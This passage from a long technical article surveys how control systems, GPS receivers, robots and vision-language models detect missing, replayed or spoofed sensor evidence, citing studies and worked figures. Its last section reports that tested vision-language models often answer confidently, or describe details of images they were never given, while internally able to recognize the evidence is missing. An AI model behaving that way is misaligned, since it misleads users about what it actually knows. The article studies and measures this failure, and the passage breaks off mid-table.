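where u is the ordinary command, which the controller computes from the latest reading, e is the test signal, with variance 0.25, and w is noise, with variance 1. The residual is

r(t+1) = y(t+1) − a y(t) − u(t) − e(t).

If the reading is genuine, the residual is w, with variance 1. A recorded reading contains an old test signal e′ and old noise w′. The ordinary command is the same as in the recording, because the controller computes it from the same reading. The residual is therefore w′ + e′ − e, with variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Without the test signal, the variance would be 1 in both cases, and the total variation distance between the histories in the two cases would be zero.

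A single residual is weak evidence. On average, each residual from a recording adds

½ (1.5 − 1 − ln 1.5) ≈ 0.047

to the natural logarithm of the odds that the readings are recorded. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them from even odds takes about 63 readings. This is an average, and in about one replay in seven the evidence after 63 readings would still favor genuine readings. If the odds of a replay were only 1 to 1,000 beforehand, it would take about 210 readings.

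The controller can do better by using its knowledge of e. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that a replay makes the residual correlate with the test signal. In the example, the correlation is about −0.41, compared with 0 for genuine readings. A check that uses this correlation gains 0.25 − ½ ln 1.25 ≈ 0.138 per reading, by a formula in Liu and colleagues' survey, so it needs only about 22 readings.

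The test signal makes control worse. If the controller cancels the whole deviation at every step, only w + e remains, so the average squared deviation rises from 1 to 1.25. In general, the added cost is

ΔJ = trace[(V + BᵀSB) Q],

where Q is the covariance of the test signal, V is the cost of control effort, and S measures the future cost of a deviation. The cost is proportional to the signal's variance. The table applies these formulas to the example.

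| Variance of the test signal | Readings needed, from the size of the residuals | Readings needed, using the known signal | Increase in average squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,280 | 117 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 63 | 22 | 25% |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 100% |

Using the known test signal matters most when it is weak. Designers usually set an acceptable loss of performance and then look for the signal that is easiest to detect. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends this design approach to nonlinear systems, and its optimized signals improved detection at every noise level in simulations.

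A frozen sensor leaves a different pattern. If the reading in the example freezes at its target of zero, the residual is exactly −e. Its variance is 0.25, which is lower than normal, so an alarm for large residuals would not go off. A check for correlation with the test signal would detect the fault almost immediately. A random signal would also help detect the delayed readings in the lander benchmark, because the response to the signal would appear several steps late.

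### Faults that leave the response intact

A sensor can respond to the test signal and still be wrong. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) simulates a sensor fault that left the response to the signal intact, so the correlation check missed it. The usual check on residuals did raise an alarm. Some constant errors pass both checks, like the undetectable level errors in the Texas City example.

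Another method does not reduce control performance. Each sensor's output passes through a filter whose settings change over time, and the controller reverses the filter. A recording made under different settings will not decode correctly. But this method tests only the connection between the sensor and the controller. If the sensor itself freezes, the filter encodes the frozen value and the controller decodes it correctly. A physical test signal passes through the machine and the sensor, so it tests both.

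Test signals also require a model of how genuine readings respond to them. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns this model while the system runs, but it assumes no attack occurs during learning. They also cite research showing that the basic methods miss attackers who understand the physical system as well as its software.

### A robot arm that receives old images

No simple equation predicts a camera's next image. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a network trained to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network predicts these numbers for the next four images from the commands the robot received, including the test signal. The detector compares the predictions with the images that arrive.

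The researchers simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. In 30 runs, they replaced its live camera images with recorded ones. The detector caught none of the replays without a test signal, but adding the signal let it catch 29 with no earlier false alarm, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it raised an alarm both before and after the replay began.

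The detector also raised false alarms in six of 30 normal runs with the test signal, and in none without it. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 8% to 39%. If the measured rates are accurate, the difference between 97% detection and 20% false alarms still implies a total variation distance of about 0.77 or more, by the bound in the first section.

In a separate test, the robot had a fallback that stopped it smoothly when the detector's confidence in a replay stayed above 90%. The fallback used trusted measurements of the arm's motion instead of the camera. The arm came within 3 centimeters of the person in 20 of 30 replays without the fallback and never did with it, though two of the stops came before the replay began. Parameshwaran and colleagues have not yet studied what happens if the person keeps moving after the robot stops.

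A live camera can also fail to show a danger. If a second person stands outside the camera's view, the images still change as expected whenever the robot moves, so the detector does not raise an alarm. The test confirms that the camera is working, but it does not reveal a hazard that doesn't respond to the robot's actions or whose response the sensors cannot register.

### Designing a test for a particular fault

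In *active fault diagnosis*, engineers choose inputs that make a healthy system and a faulty one produce different readings. This can work for faults that change how the system responds to commands.

Suppose a healthy motor moves a robot 1 centimeter per unit of command, a worn one moves it 0.8 centimeters, and the position sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. With a command of 0, both motors stay still and the total variation distance between the distributions of their readings is 0. A command of 5 raises the distance to 0.38, and a command of 20 raises it to 0.95.

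In *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults in linear discrete-time systems*, Münster (2026) chooses inputs that maximize a statistical distance of this kind within set constraints. In a simulation of a simple mechanical system, this method worked better than passive fault detection.

If the sensor's error can never exceed 1 centimeter, a single test with any command above 10 can show for certain whether the motor is healthy or worn, because the healthy motor's lowest possible reading is higher than the worn motor's highest. *ZETA* (2025), a software library, includes a program that designs input sequences to separate the possible outputs of several linear models in this way. But the user has to supply a model of each fault, so the guarantee doesn't cover faults the user hasn't considered.

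The test itself can be dangerous. A driver on an icy road can check the grip by gently tapping the brakes on an empty straight, but the same tap in a bend may cause a skid. An agent can often reduce the danger by replacing one strong test with many weak ones. In the motor example, 100 commands of 2 units are as informative as one command of 20, if the sensor errors are independent. However, many weak tests take longer than one strong test, and a danger such as a rising level in a tank may not leave enough time for them.

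A proof in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) assumes that at least one permitted input can distinguish the possible faults. Sometimes safety rules exclude every such input, and the agent then needs another sensor or a fallback that is acceptable for every possible fault.

### Paying to observe

An agent may also incur a cost to get information. In the model in *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022), a controller can observe the state at each step for a fixed cost. If it does not, it has to repeat its last action and cannot see the rewards it earns.

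*Monitored Markov decision processes* separate the reward an agent earns from the reward it sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves, so the agent no longer receives feedback even though the task and its rewards stay the same. A "monitor" determines which rewards the agent sees, and the agent can influence it, for instance by carrying a device or moving to an area with instruments. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes these models, which may hide the reward, from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which hide part of the state.

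*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example of an agent that can press a button to make its rewards visible, but loses reward while the monitoring is on. The best policy is to leave the monitoring off and go straight to the square with the reward, but the agent has to press the button first to learn this. Likewise, the program in the earlier example that sends emergency patients home would have to pay for follow-up calls to learn which of its decisions caused harm.

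Many learning algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus, such as β/√N, to an action's estimated reward. Here β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Kazemipour and colleagues count only the tries after which the agent saw the reward. The bonus falls from β after one such try to β/10 after 100. If the agent can never see the reward, N stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent keeps trying the action forever.

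They therefore make the agent assume the worst possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen. In their example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts, it chooses the gold. This pessimism could also make the agent avoid actions whose rewards are observable but hard to observe, so a separate part of the algorithm makes it look for those rewards.

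Kazemipour and colleagues proved a limit on how much experience the agent needs to come close to the best worst-case policy. Their algorithm also learned faster than an earlier one in about four dozen test problems. It can be too cautious, because the agent avoids any action whose reward it can't observe if a known alternative is better than that action's worst case, even if the action is harmless.

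The method also assumes that the monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing, so the agent knows when a reward is missing and can be cautious. A replayed reading breaks this assumption because the agent receives a normal number and has no reason to be cautious. The agent would need a test signal to discover that the number is old.

### Testing when everything looks normal

An agent that tests its sensors only when it suspects a problem may never start testing. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of setting the strength of a test signal for machine tools. One was a simple rule that strengthened the signal in proportion to the estimated probability that sensor readings were being replayed. This rule was slower or less reliable than the other method because the signal was too weak at first to produce much evidence, which kept the estimated probability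 low.

The other was a policy that an agent learned by trial and error, with rewards for confident detection and penalties for energy use and poor control. It kept a moderate signal running during normal operation. In a simulation of a Siemens controller, it detected replays after about one step on average. When the researchers kept only the energy penalty, the delay rose to 34 steps. When they rewarded only confident detection, the delay fell to zero, but the signal disturbed the machine about 100 times as much. In a test on a real motor, the detector identified a replay with certainty within five readings.

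A designer can also estimate how often to run a separate test. Suppose a sensor freezes once in 1,000 steps on average, each step with a frozen sensor reduces the agent's reward by 10, and a reliable test reduces it by 5. Testing every n steps then reduces reward by 5/n per step. A frozen sensor goes unnoticed for about n/2 steps, which reduces reward by another 0.001 × 10 × n/2 = 0.005n per step. The total loss is lowest when n is √(5/0.005), or about 32, so the agent should test every 32 steps even if every reading looks normal.

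This calculation requires knowing how often the sensor freezes. The agent may be unable to learn this from untested readings, so it can start by testing often. If frequent tests find no freeze in 3,000 steps, the agent can be about 95% confident that the sensor freezes less than once per 1,000 steps, and can then test less often.

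## Satellite navigation receivers that warn when a position cannot be trusted

An aircraft's GPS receiver cannot send a test signal through a satellite, but it usually picks up more satellites than it needs to work out a position, so it can check whether their signals are consistent. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. The aviation community has known about RAIM since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* by ARAIM TSG, a group of American and European experts working on an advanced version.

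RAIM has a calculated limit on how often it may miss a dangerous error, whereas most of the detectors described so far have measured detection rates.

### The terms of the guarantee

The *alert limit* is the largest position error acceptable for a given operation. The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and the warning. *Integrity risk* is the probability that the error passes the alert limit and no warning follows in time.

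The receiver cannot measure its actual error, so it calculates a distance called the *protection level*. The probability that the error exceeds this distance without a warning should be no greater than the permitted integrity risk. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew must not rely on the position for that operation.

An approach type called LPV-200 uses satellites to guide an aircraft down to 200 feet above the runway threshold. ARAIM TSG lists these requirements:

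| Requirement | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m | 99.99999% |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 99.99999% |
| Vertical accuracy when nothing is faulty | 10 m | 99.99999% |
| Vertical error at which the monitor should respond to a fault | 15 m | 99.999% |
| Ordinary vertical accuracy | 4 m | 95% |

The time to alert matters because the aircraft keeps descending. If it descends at 3.5 meters per second and the time to alert is six seconds, it can lose 21 meters of height before the crew receives a warning.

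A probability of 99.99999% leaves a risk of one in ten million. Nobody can check this by counting accidents, since 95% confidence would require about 30 million approaches without an undetected error. Engineers instead calculate the risk by multiplying the rate of faults by the chance of missing one. International standards allow a GPS satellite at most one large, unannounced range error per 100,000 hours. If eight satellites are in view and such a fault lasts an hour, the chance that one of them is faulty at any moment is about 8 in 100,000. That is 800 times the permitted risk, so the monitor may miss at most one dangerous fault in 800.

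### How disagreement reveals a fault

A receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. It must solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With only four satellites, it has just enough measurements to find these four unknowns, so it always finds a position that fits them all perfectly, even if one measurement is wrong.

With more satellites, usually no position fits exactly. If the vector y holds the measurements, x the four unknowns, and the matrix G the directions to the satellites, the receiver chooses the least-squares solution

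x̂ = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀy,

which makes the sum of the squared residuals, ‖y − Gx̂‖², as small as possible. An alarm sounds if even this smallest sum exceeds a threshold.

The same method works for a train on a straight track, where the only unknown is the distance along it. Suppose the train is at 500 meters, and three sensors each measure this distance with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 meter. The least-squares estimate is then the average of the three measurements.

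| Situation | Readings (m) | Estimate | Error | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 500.5, 499.2, 500.3 | 500 m | 0 m | 1 |
| Third sensor reads 12 m too high | 500.5, 499.2, 512.3 | 504 m | 4 m | 104 |
| All three read 12 m too high | 512.5, 511.2, 512.3 | 512 m | 12 m | 1 |

With three healthy sensors, the sum exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/2), so a threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in 100,000 checks. The fault in one sensor produces a sum of 104 and sets off the alarm. The fault common to all three causes a position error three times as large but does not change the residuals.

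The train can also identify the faulty sensor, because the first two readings differ by only 1.3 meters, while the third differs from them by 11.8 and 13.1 meters. With only two sensors, a disagreement would show that one was wrong but not which.

The same reasoning applies to satellite positioning, which has three more unknowns. *The Global Positioning System* (National Academies, 1995) explains that five satellites may be enough to detect a large error, and six to identify its source. With five, the receiver can't tell which satellite is faulty, because any four of them fit a position perfectly. With six, it can compare groups of five, and normally only the group without the faulty satellite fits well. A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in detecting a fault.

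The receiver can exclude the wrong sensor. If the first two sensors on the train both read 12 meters too high and the third is correct, the receiver will exclude the third.

### Calculating the protection level

The size of the disagreement does not directly show how wrong the position is, because some satellites influence the position far more than others. *Experiences with RAIM Altitude Aided RAIM and FDI Risks and Benefits* points out that simple methods based only on the residuals ignore the geometry of the satellites.

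Suppose two of the train's sensors are less precise, with a standard deviation of 3 meters, so the estimate gives 82% of the weight to the first sensor. If the first sensor reads 9 meters too high, the estimate moves by 7.4 meters. The sum of the squared residuals, each scaled by its sensor's precision, rises by only about 15, which usually won't trigger the alarm. With three equally precise sensors, the same fault would move the estimate by 3 meters and raise the sum by 54.

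The protection level accounts for this. With three equally precise sensors, a fault in one has to reach about 9.7 meters before the alarm catches it at least 999 times in 1,000. The alarm may miss smaller faults, but averaging divides them by three, so they move the estimate by at most 3.2 meters. Adding 1.7 meters for random errors, which is three standard deviations of the average, gives a protection level of about 5 meters. If each sensor is faulty one time in 100,000, the risk of a larger error without an alarm is below one in ten million.

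The train can use this position if the alert limit is 10 meters, but not if it is 4 meters, even when the three readings agree perfectly.

This calculation needs only the number of sensors, their precision and their fault rates, not their readings, so a pilot can find out before takeoff where the check will be unavailable. The Wise Pilot's *RAIM Prediction*, on a training site, describes how receivers and computer programs do this for points along a route. It also explains that one kind of in-flight warning means there are too few satellites for the check, so the receiver cannot determine whether the position is correct. A separate warning covers inconsistent satellite signals. When many of the detectors in earlier sections give no warning, they may have checked and found nothing, or they may have had no means of checking.

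RAIM with GPS alone cannot meet the requirements of every operation. Blanch (2012) reported that it could bound horizontal error to one nautical mile worldwide, or to 0.3 nautical miles with reduced availability. Even the smaller bound is 556 meters, about 14 times the horizontal alert limit for LPV-200.

### Faults that occur together

A receiver has more measurements to compare when it also uses satellites from other countries' systems. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* gives the number in view as 25 to 35, compared with five to ten from a single system. But more satellites also make it more likely that at least one is faulty.

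Traditional RAIM protects against one fault at a time. If 30 satellites each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that two are faulty at once is about 4 in 100 million, nearly half the permitted risk. If 15 of them belong to a newer system with a fault rate ten times as high, the chance of two faults among those 15 alone is about one in a million, ten times the permitted risk. Advanced RAIM must therefore account for each system's fault rate, which ARAIM TSG expects to be higher for new systems and to fall as they mature.

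These figures assume that faults are independent. If one cause, such as a bad software update, affected all of a system's satellites once in a million hours, the risk could exceed the permitted level without any disagreement among the satellites' signals. Satellites from a second system would reveal the fault because they do not share its cause.

The official requirements also leave out faults in the receiver. CAAP (2023), the Philippine aviation authority's version of the international rules, specifies performance for satellites combined with a "fault-free" receiver, which by definition has no failures that affect integrity. A manufacturer has to show separately that its receiver is close to fault-free.

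### Jamming and false signals

The list of satellite faults does not include deliberate interference. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January 2026 when the crews of seven ships bound for Long Beach got on the radio. Aviation Week's *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* cites the crash of a King Air, a small twin-engine plane, earlier in 2026 as a reason for concern about GPS, but this does not establish that interference caused the crash.

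Interference with satellite navigation is far more common than accidents. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, about 57 a day. A separate working group estimated that false signals affected 41,000 flights in one month. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* found that the Federal Aviation Administration still had work to do to prevent such attacks on aviation communications.

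Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise. As the receiver loses satellites, it first becomes unable to check its position and then unable to calculate one. It can report both failures, so the crew knows it has lost the use of the receiver.

Spoofing replaces the satellites' signals with false ones. If a receiver gets a false signal for one satellite and genuine signals from the others, the measurements disagree and the alarm can sound. But a transmitter can calculate the distance to every satellite from some false location and imitate them all. The false measurements then fit together as well as genuine ones, as in the last row of the train example. The total variation distance between the residuals for a true position and those for a false one can be zero, and adding more false satellites would only increase the agreement.

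Detecting this requires a sensor that the transmitter does not control. An inertial navigation system tracks the aircraft's movement by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, so it can reveal a sudden jump in the GPS position. A gradual shift is harder to catch because small errors in the inertial system also add up, as they did in the mass balance at Texas City. A good system may drift by about one nautical mile per hour, or half a meter per second. If a false signal pulls the GPS position away at 0.3 meters per second, the difference between the two systems stays within normal drift, but the position error passes the 40-meter alert limit after a little over two minutes.

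The same reasoning applies to any set of redundant sensors. Comparing images from three identical cameras can reveal a crack in one lens, but fog may make an occupied road look empty in all three.

### Setting an alarm from normal runs

A towel-folding robot has no equation comparable to the one for satellites, and nobody can list all the ways folding a towel can fail. Researchers can still give the robot's alarm a different kind of guarantee with *conformal prediction*, which sets the alarm threshold from a record of normal runs.

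Suppose a detector gives each run a score that should be higher when something is wrong. Researchers collect the scores of n normal runs, called the calibration set, and choose a target false-alarm rate α. They sort the scores and set the threshold at number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 normal runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the alarm sounds when a new score is higher than the 95th smallest.

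If the new run is also normal and resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% probability. This argument does not depend on how the detector works or how the scores are distributed.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 runs, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%.

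The rule limits false alarms but not missed dangers. A detector that outputs a random number also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it catches only 5% of dangers. In navigation, the permitted integrity risk instead limits how often dangerous errors go unreported.

The rule also needs a large calibration set for a small target, because k cannot be larger than n. The lowest possible target is 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 runs. A target of one in ten million would take almost ten million normal runs.

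The method needs another adjustment for tasks with many steps, because an alarm with a 5% chance of sounding by mistake at each of 50 independent steps will sound in 92% of normal runs. To limit false alarms over a whole run, researchers can apply the rule to each run's highest score. They can also build a band that follows the average score as it changes during a task, and calibrate the band's width on whole runs.

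### Failure alarms for robots

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested such alarms on robots that learned by imitating people. Their detector, FIPER, combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, much like the out-of-distribution scores for the lunar lander. The other measures how much the control program's plans differ when it generates many of them for the robot's next movements. The alarm sounds only if both scores, summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds.

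The researchers calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, then changed the objects or starting positions to cause more failures. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task | Test runs | Balanced accuracy | Average step of first alarm in detected failures |
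|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks into matching boxes (simulated) | 400 | 66% | 24 of 75 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 73% | 34 of 120 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place (simulated) | 300 | 71% | 12 of 38 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 85% | 23 of 70 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 96% | 6 of 22 |

The alarm caught all 10 failures with the rope, but a detector that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. Two of these failures happened after the researchers had rotated the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera image did not show this change, which became visible only after the robot had put down one end and the rope sprang back.

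These results come from a threshold that treats each step separately, so the guarantee does not cover it. Römer and colleagues also tested two thresholds that the guarantee does cover.

| Threshold | Covered by the guarantee | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | First alarm, as a share of the maximum run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Band calibrated on whole runs | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
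| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |

Switching to the band cut false alarms by more than half, but missed failures rose from 9% to 28%. The researchers also chose the threshold type and time window length that worked best across these same five tasks, so the results for the best version may be slightly optimistic.

Even the band's false-alarm rate of 16% is well above the targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. This is probably partly because many of the successful test runs were under changed conditions, and the guarantee covers only runs like those in the calibration set. The calibration sets were also small, and by the rule above, a set of 10 runs cannot support any target below 1/11, or about 9%.

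Requiring both scores to be high preserves the guarantee, because the combined alarm cannot sound more often than an alarm based on either score alone. If the detector sounded an alarm when either score was high, the false-alarm rate could be as high as twice the target.

### When conditions change

A change in conditions can invalidate a failure detector's calibration even when the robot succeeds. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, had a two-armed robot fold a red towel and clean up a spill. They then changed both tasks. For the folding, they crumpled the towel at the start and put a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they gave the robot a green towel, although it had trained with white and gray ones. Most of the detectors, using thresholds set under normal conditions, flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones.

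Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but this requires collecting new runs for every change, which is impossible when nobody has noticed the change. The best balanced accuracy on the real robot averaged about 74% across the conditions tested. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the false alarms were reasonable, because the robot was often slow or jerky even when it finished the task.

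Detectors that learn from failures as well as successes may cope better with new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reads the internal signals of large models that control robots from images and written instructions. In simulation, its average AUROC was 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones, where the best alternative scored 0.74. Its thresholds came from the familiar tasks, so the guarantee does not formally extend to new ones.

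In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.41 with one control model. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54, but an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73. With another model, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 of a constant alarm.

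Another approach is to predict what the robot's next action will do. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained one network to recognize signs of failure in camera images and another to predict how those signs would change after a proposed action. In three tasks with a real robot, their method's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, compared with 51%, 76% and 80% for FIPER on the same runs. In a simulated test, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the researchers gave it actions from a different run, so it was using the action as well as the image.

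### What learned agents can take from navigation

Alert limits and times to alert carry over easily because they depend on the task, not the detector. A designer can decide how far a robot's hand may stray toward a person and how quickly a warning must follow, as in the driver-alert calculation for fog. The robot studies mostly report the time from the start of a run to the first alarm. To compare this with a time to alert, researchers would have to record when the danger began.

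Learned agents could also adopt a separate warning for when the check is unavailable. For instance, a robot could report that its calibration set contains no green towels, if it can reliably recognize that the towel is green and that the color matters.

A limit on missed dangers is much harder to transfer. Conformal prediction can supply one if researchers have examples of failures. With 99 failed runs, an alarm that sounds whenever a run's score is at least as high as the fifth-lowest score among them misses at most 5% of similar failures on average. But that threshold may cause far too many false alarms. An alarm can catch 95% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate only if the total variation distance between failed and successful runs is at least 0.90, by the bound in the first section. The 5% limit on misses also applies only to failures like those in the sample, and Römer and colleagues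 chose not to use failed runs because failures can be dangerous to produce and too varied to cover.

The navigation guarantee avoids this problem by splitting the risk into parts that engineers can estimate separately. Thirty satellites operate for a total of about 2.6 million hours in ten years. If each developed one fault per 100,000 hours, there would be about 26 faults, enough to estimate the rate roughly. Engineers then use geometry to calculate how far each fault can move the position before the alarm sounds.

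Parts of a robot fit this pattern. Engineers can list the ways a joint sensor fails, count how often each happens, and calculate how far the arm could move before a second sensor disagreed. They have no such list for everything the robot might misinterpret in a camera image, and they don't know how often it will fail on unfamiliar objects. For those dangers, they can only measure how well the robot's alarm performed on past cases. The same is true of a navigation receiver facing a spoofer, because people don't transmit false signals at a stable rate.

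## Vision and language models that answer without the evidence

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. Unlike a navigation receiver or a robot's alarm, which can only output a number or a warning, it can explain that an image does not show enough to answer a question. In tests, many of these models answer anyway, even when they are given no image at all.

### Driving questions with the images blacked out

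In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models (VLMs) on questions about road scenes, such as whether a car is turning and what the driver should do next. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The researchers showed the models clear images, images degraded in 15 ways (including by fog, darkness, an obstructed lens and a crashed camera), and completely black images.

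The table shows how often some of the models correctly identified an object's motion from three options. People got 93.3% of these questions right with clear images.

| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
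| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o scored much higher without seeing anything, so the images probably contributed little to its score. On black images, the larger Qwen2-VL and Phi-3 did worse than guessing, perhaps because they sometimes declined to choose, which counts as an error.

The models could answer without seeing the scene because the questions contained clues. Many questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates in the image, and the smaller Qwen2-VL's answers to black images suggest that it used this information. Some answers are also much more common than others. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was correct for about 79% of questions about the car's own next movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but one version of LLaVA-1.5 still chose "going ahead" no matter how the image was damaged.

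Open-ended questions are even easier to answer without seeing the road, since advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any road. A second language model graded these answers out of 100, and GPT-4o's driving plans scored 75.8 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones.

The choice of questions may also have hidden the problem. Xie and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, because they took a correct answer as a sign that the image contained enough information. But GPT-4o did just as well on black images, so its correct answers are weak evidence that the original images contained enough information.

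When the question mentioned the damage, for example by referring to "the snowy day", GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by up to 14 percentage points. Some models began to reply that they could not determine the answer from the image. That may be the safest reply for a car, but it is marked wrong on a multiple-choice test.

A program that checks whether every pixel is black would recognize a black image every time, so this is not a case of aliasing. The models received evidence that something was wrong but did not use it, and better training can fix that kind of failure. Fog is harder, as the discussion of Tesla's cameras showed. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists newer driving tests, including one that combines cameras, lidar and radar in real fog, rain and snow.

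### Newer tests of missing evidence

Later models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images in 20 fields, without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind testers often add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

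Four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks without the images. A small text-only model, trained on public questions about chest X-rays, outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark. A high score on an image benchmark therefore does not show that a model uses the images. A better check is to ask each question with and without its image and see whether the answers change.

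Models also differ in which questions they decline. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three models declined none of the 1,300 questions asked without images. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting objects.

Removing an image is a crude test because real images usually show something. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) used unedited photographs in which the relevant detail was too small, hidden behind something or outside the frame. For example, a question might ask for the number on a distant billboard too blurred to read. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and a human reviewer confirmed 93 of the 100 they reviewed.

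He and Chen asked 11 models each question directly, and separately asked them whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions recognized when asked to judge | Answerable questions recognized when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
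| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

These are not the strongest models of late 2026, but all of them show a large gap between the first two columns. Most of the models could recognize that evidence was missing but answered anyway. Claude-Haiku-4.5's high score in the second column is less impressive than it looks, because it also judged most of the answerable questions unanswerable.

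He and Chen found the same information in the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. They averaged the activations for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, then measured where each new question fell on the line between the two averages. In a small Qwen model that was about to answer directly, this position separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of about 0.90. They suspect that ordinary training rewards answering so consistently that this information rarely affects the reply.

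### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mathematically why ordinary training barely discourages a model from ignoring its images. During training, a model incurs a loss of −log p when it gives the correct answer a probability of p. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and the image. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds:

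I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half the answers are "yes", ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the model's average loss. If 95% are "yes", it adds only 0.20. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never affects what the model does with them.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on the same question with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and one from an unrelated field. The models had to answer when shown the correct image and decline when shown any of the others. An earlier training stage had taught them to match questions with their images.

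The researchers applied this method to 10 models, some more than once with different random seeds. When given a black or wrong image, the models answered as if the evidence were there in 45–88% of cases before training and 3–18% afterward. Another model judged the replies, and a comparison with human judgments suggests it overestimated these rates.

Ahmed and colleagues retrained one model on different sets of examples, without the matching stage, to find out which examples mattered. The first three columns of results show how often the model answered without valid evidence.

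| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image of the same kind | Unrelated image | Declined with the correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
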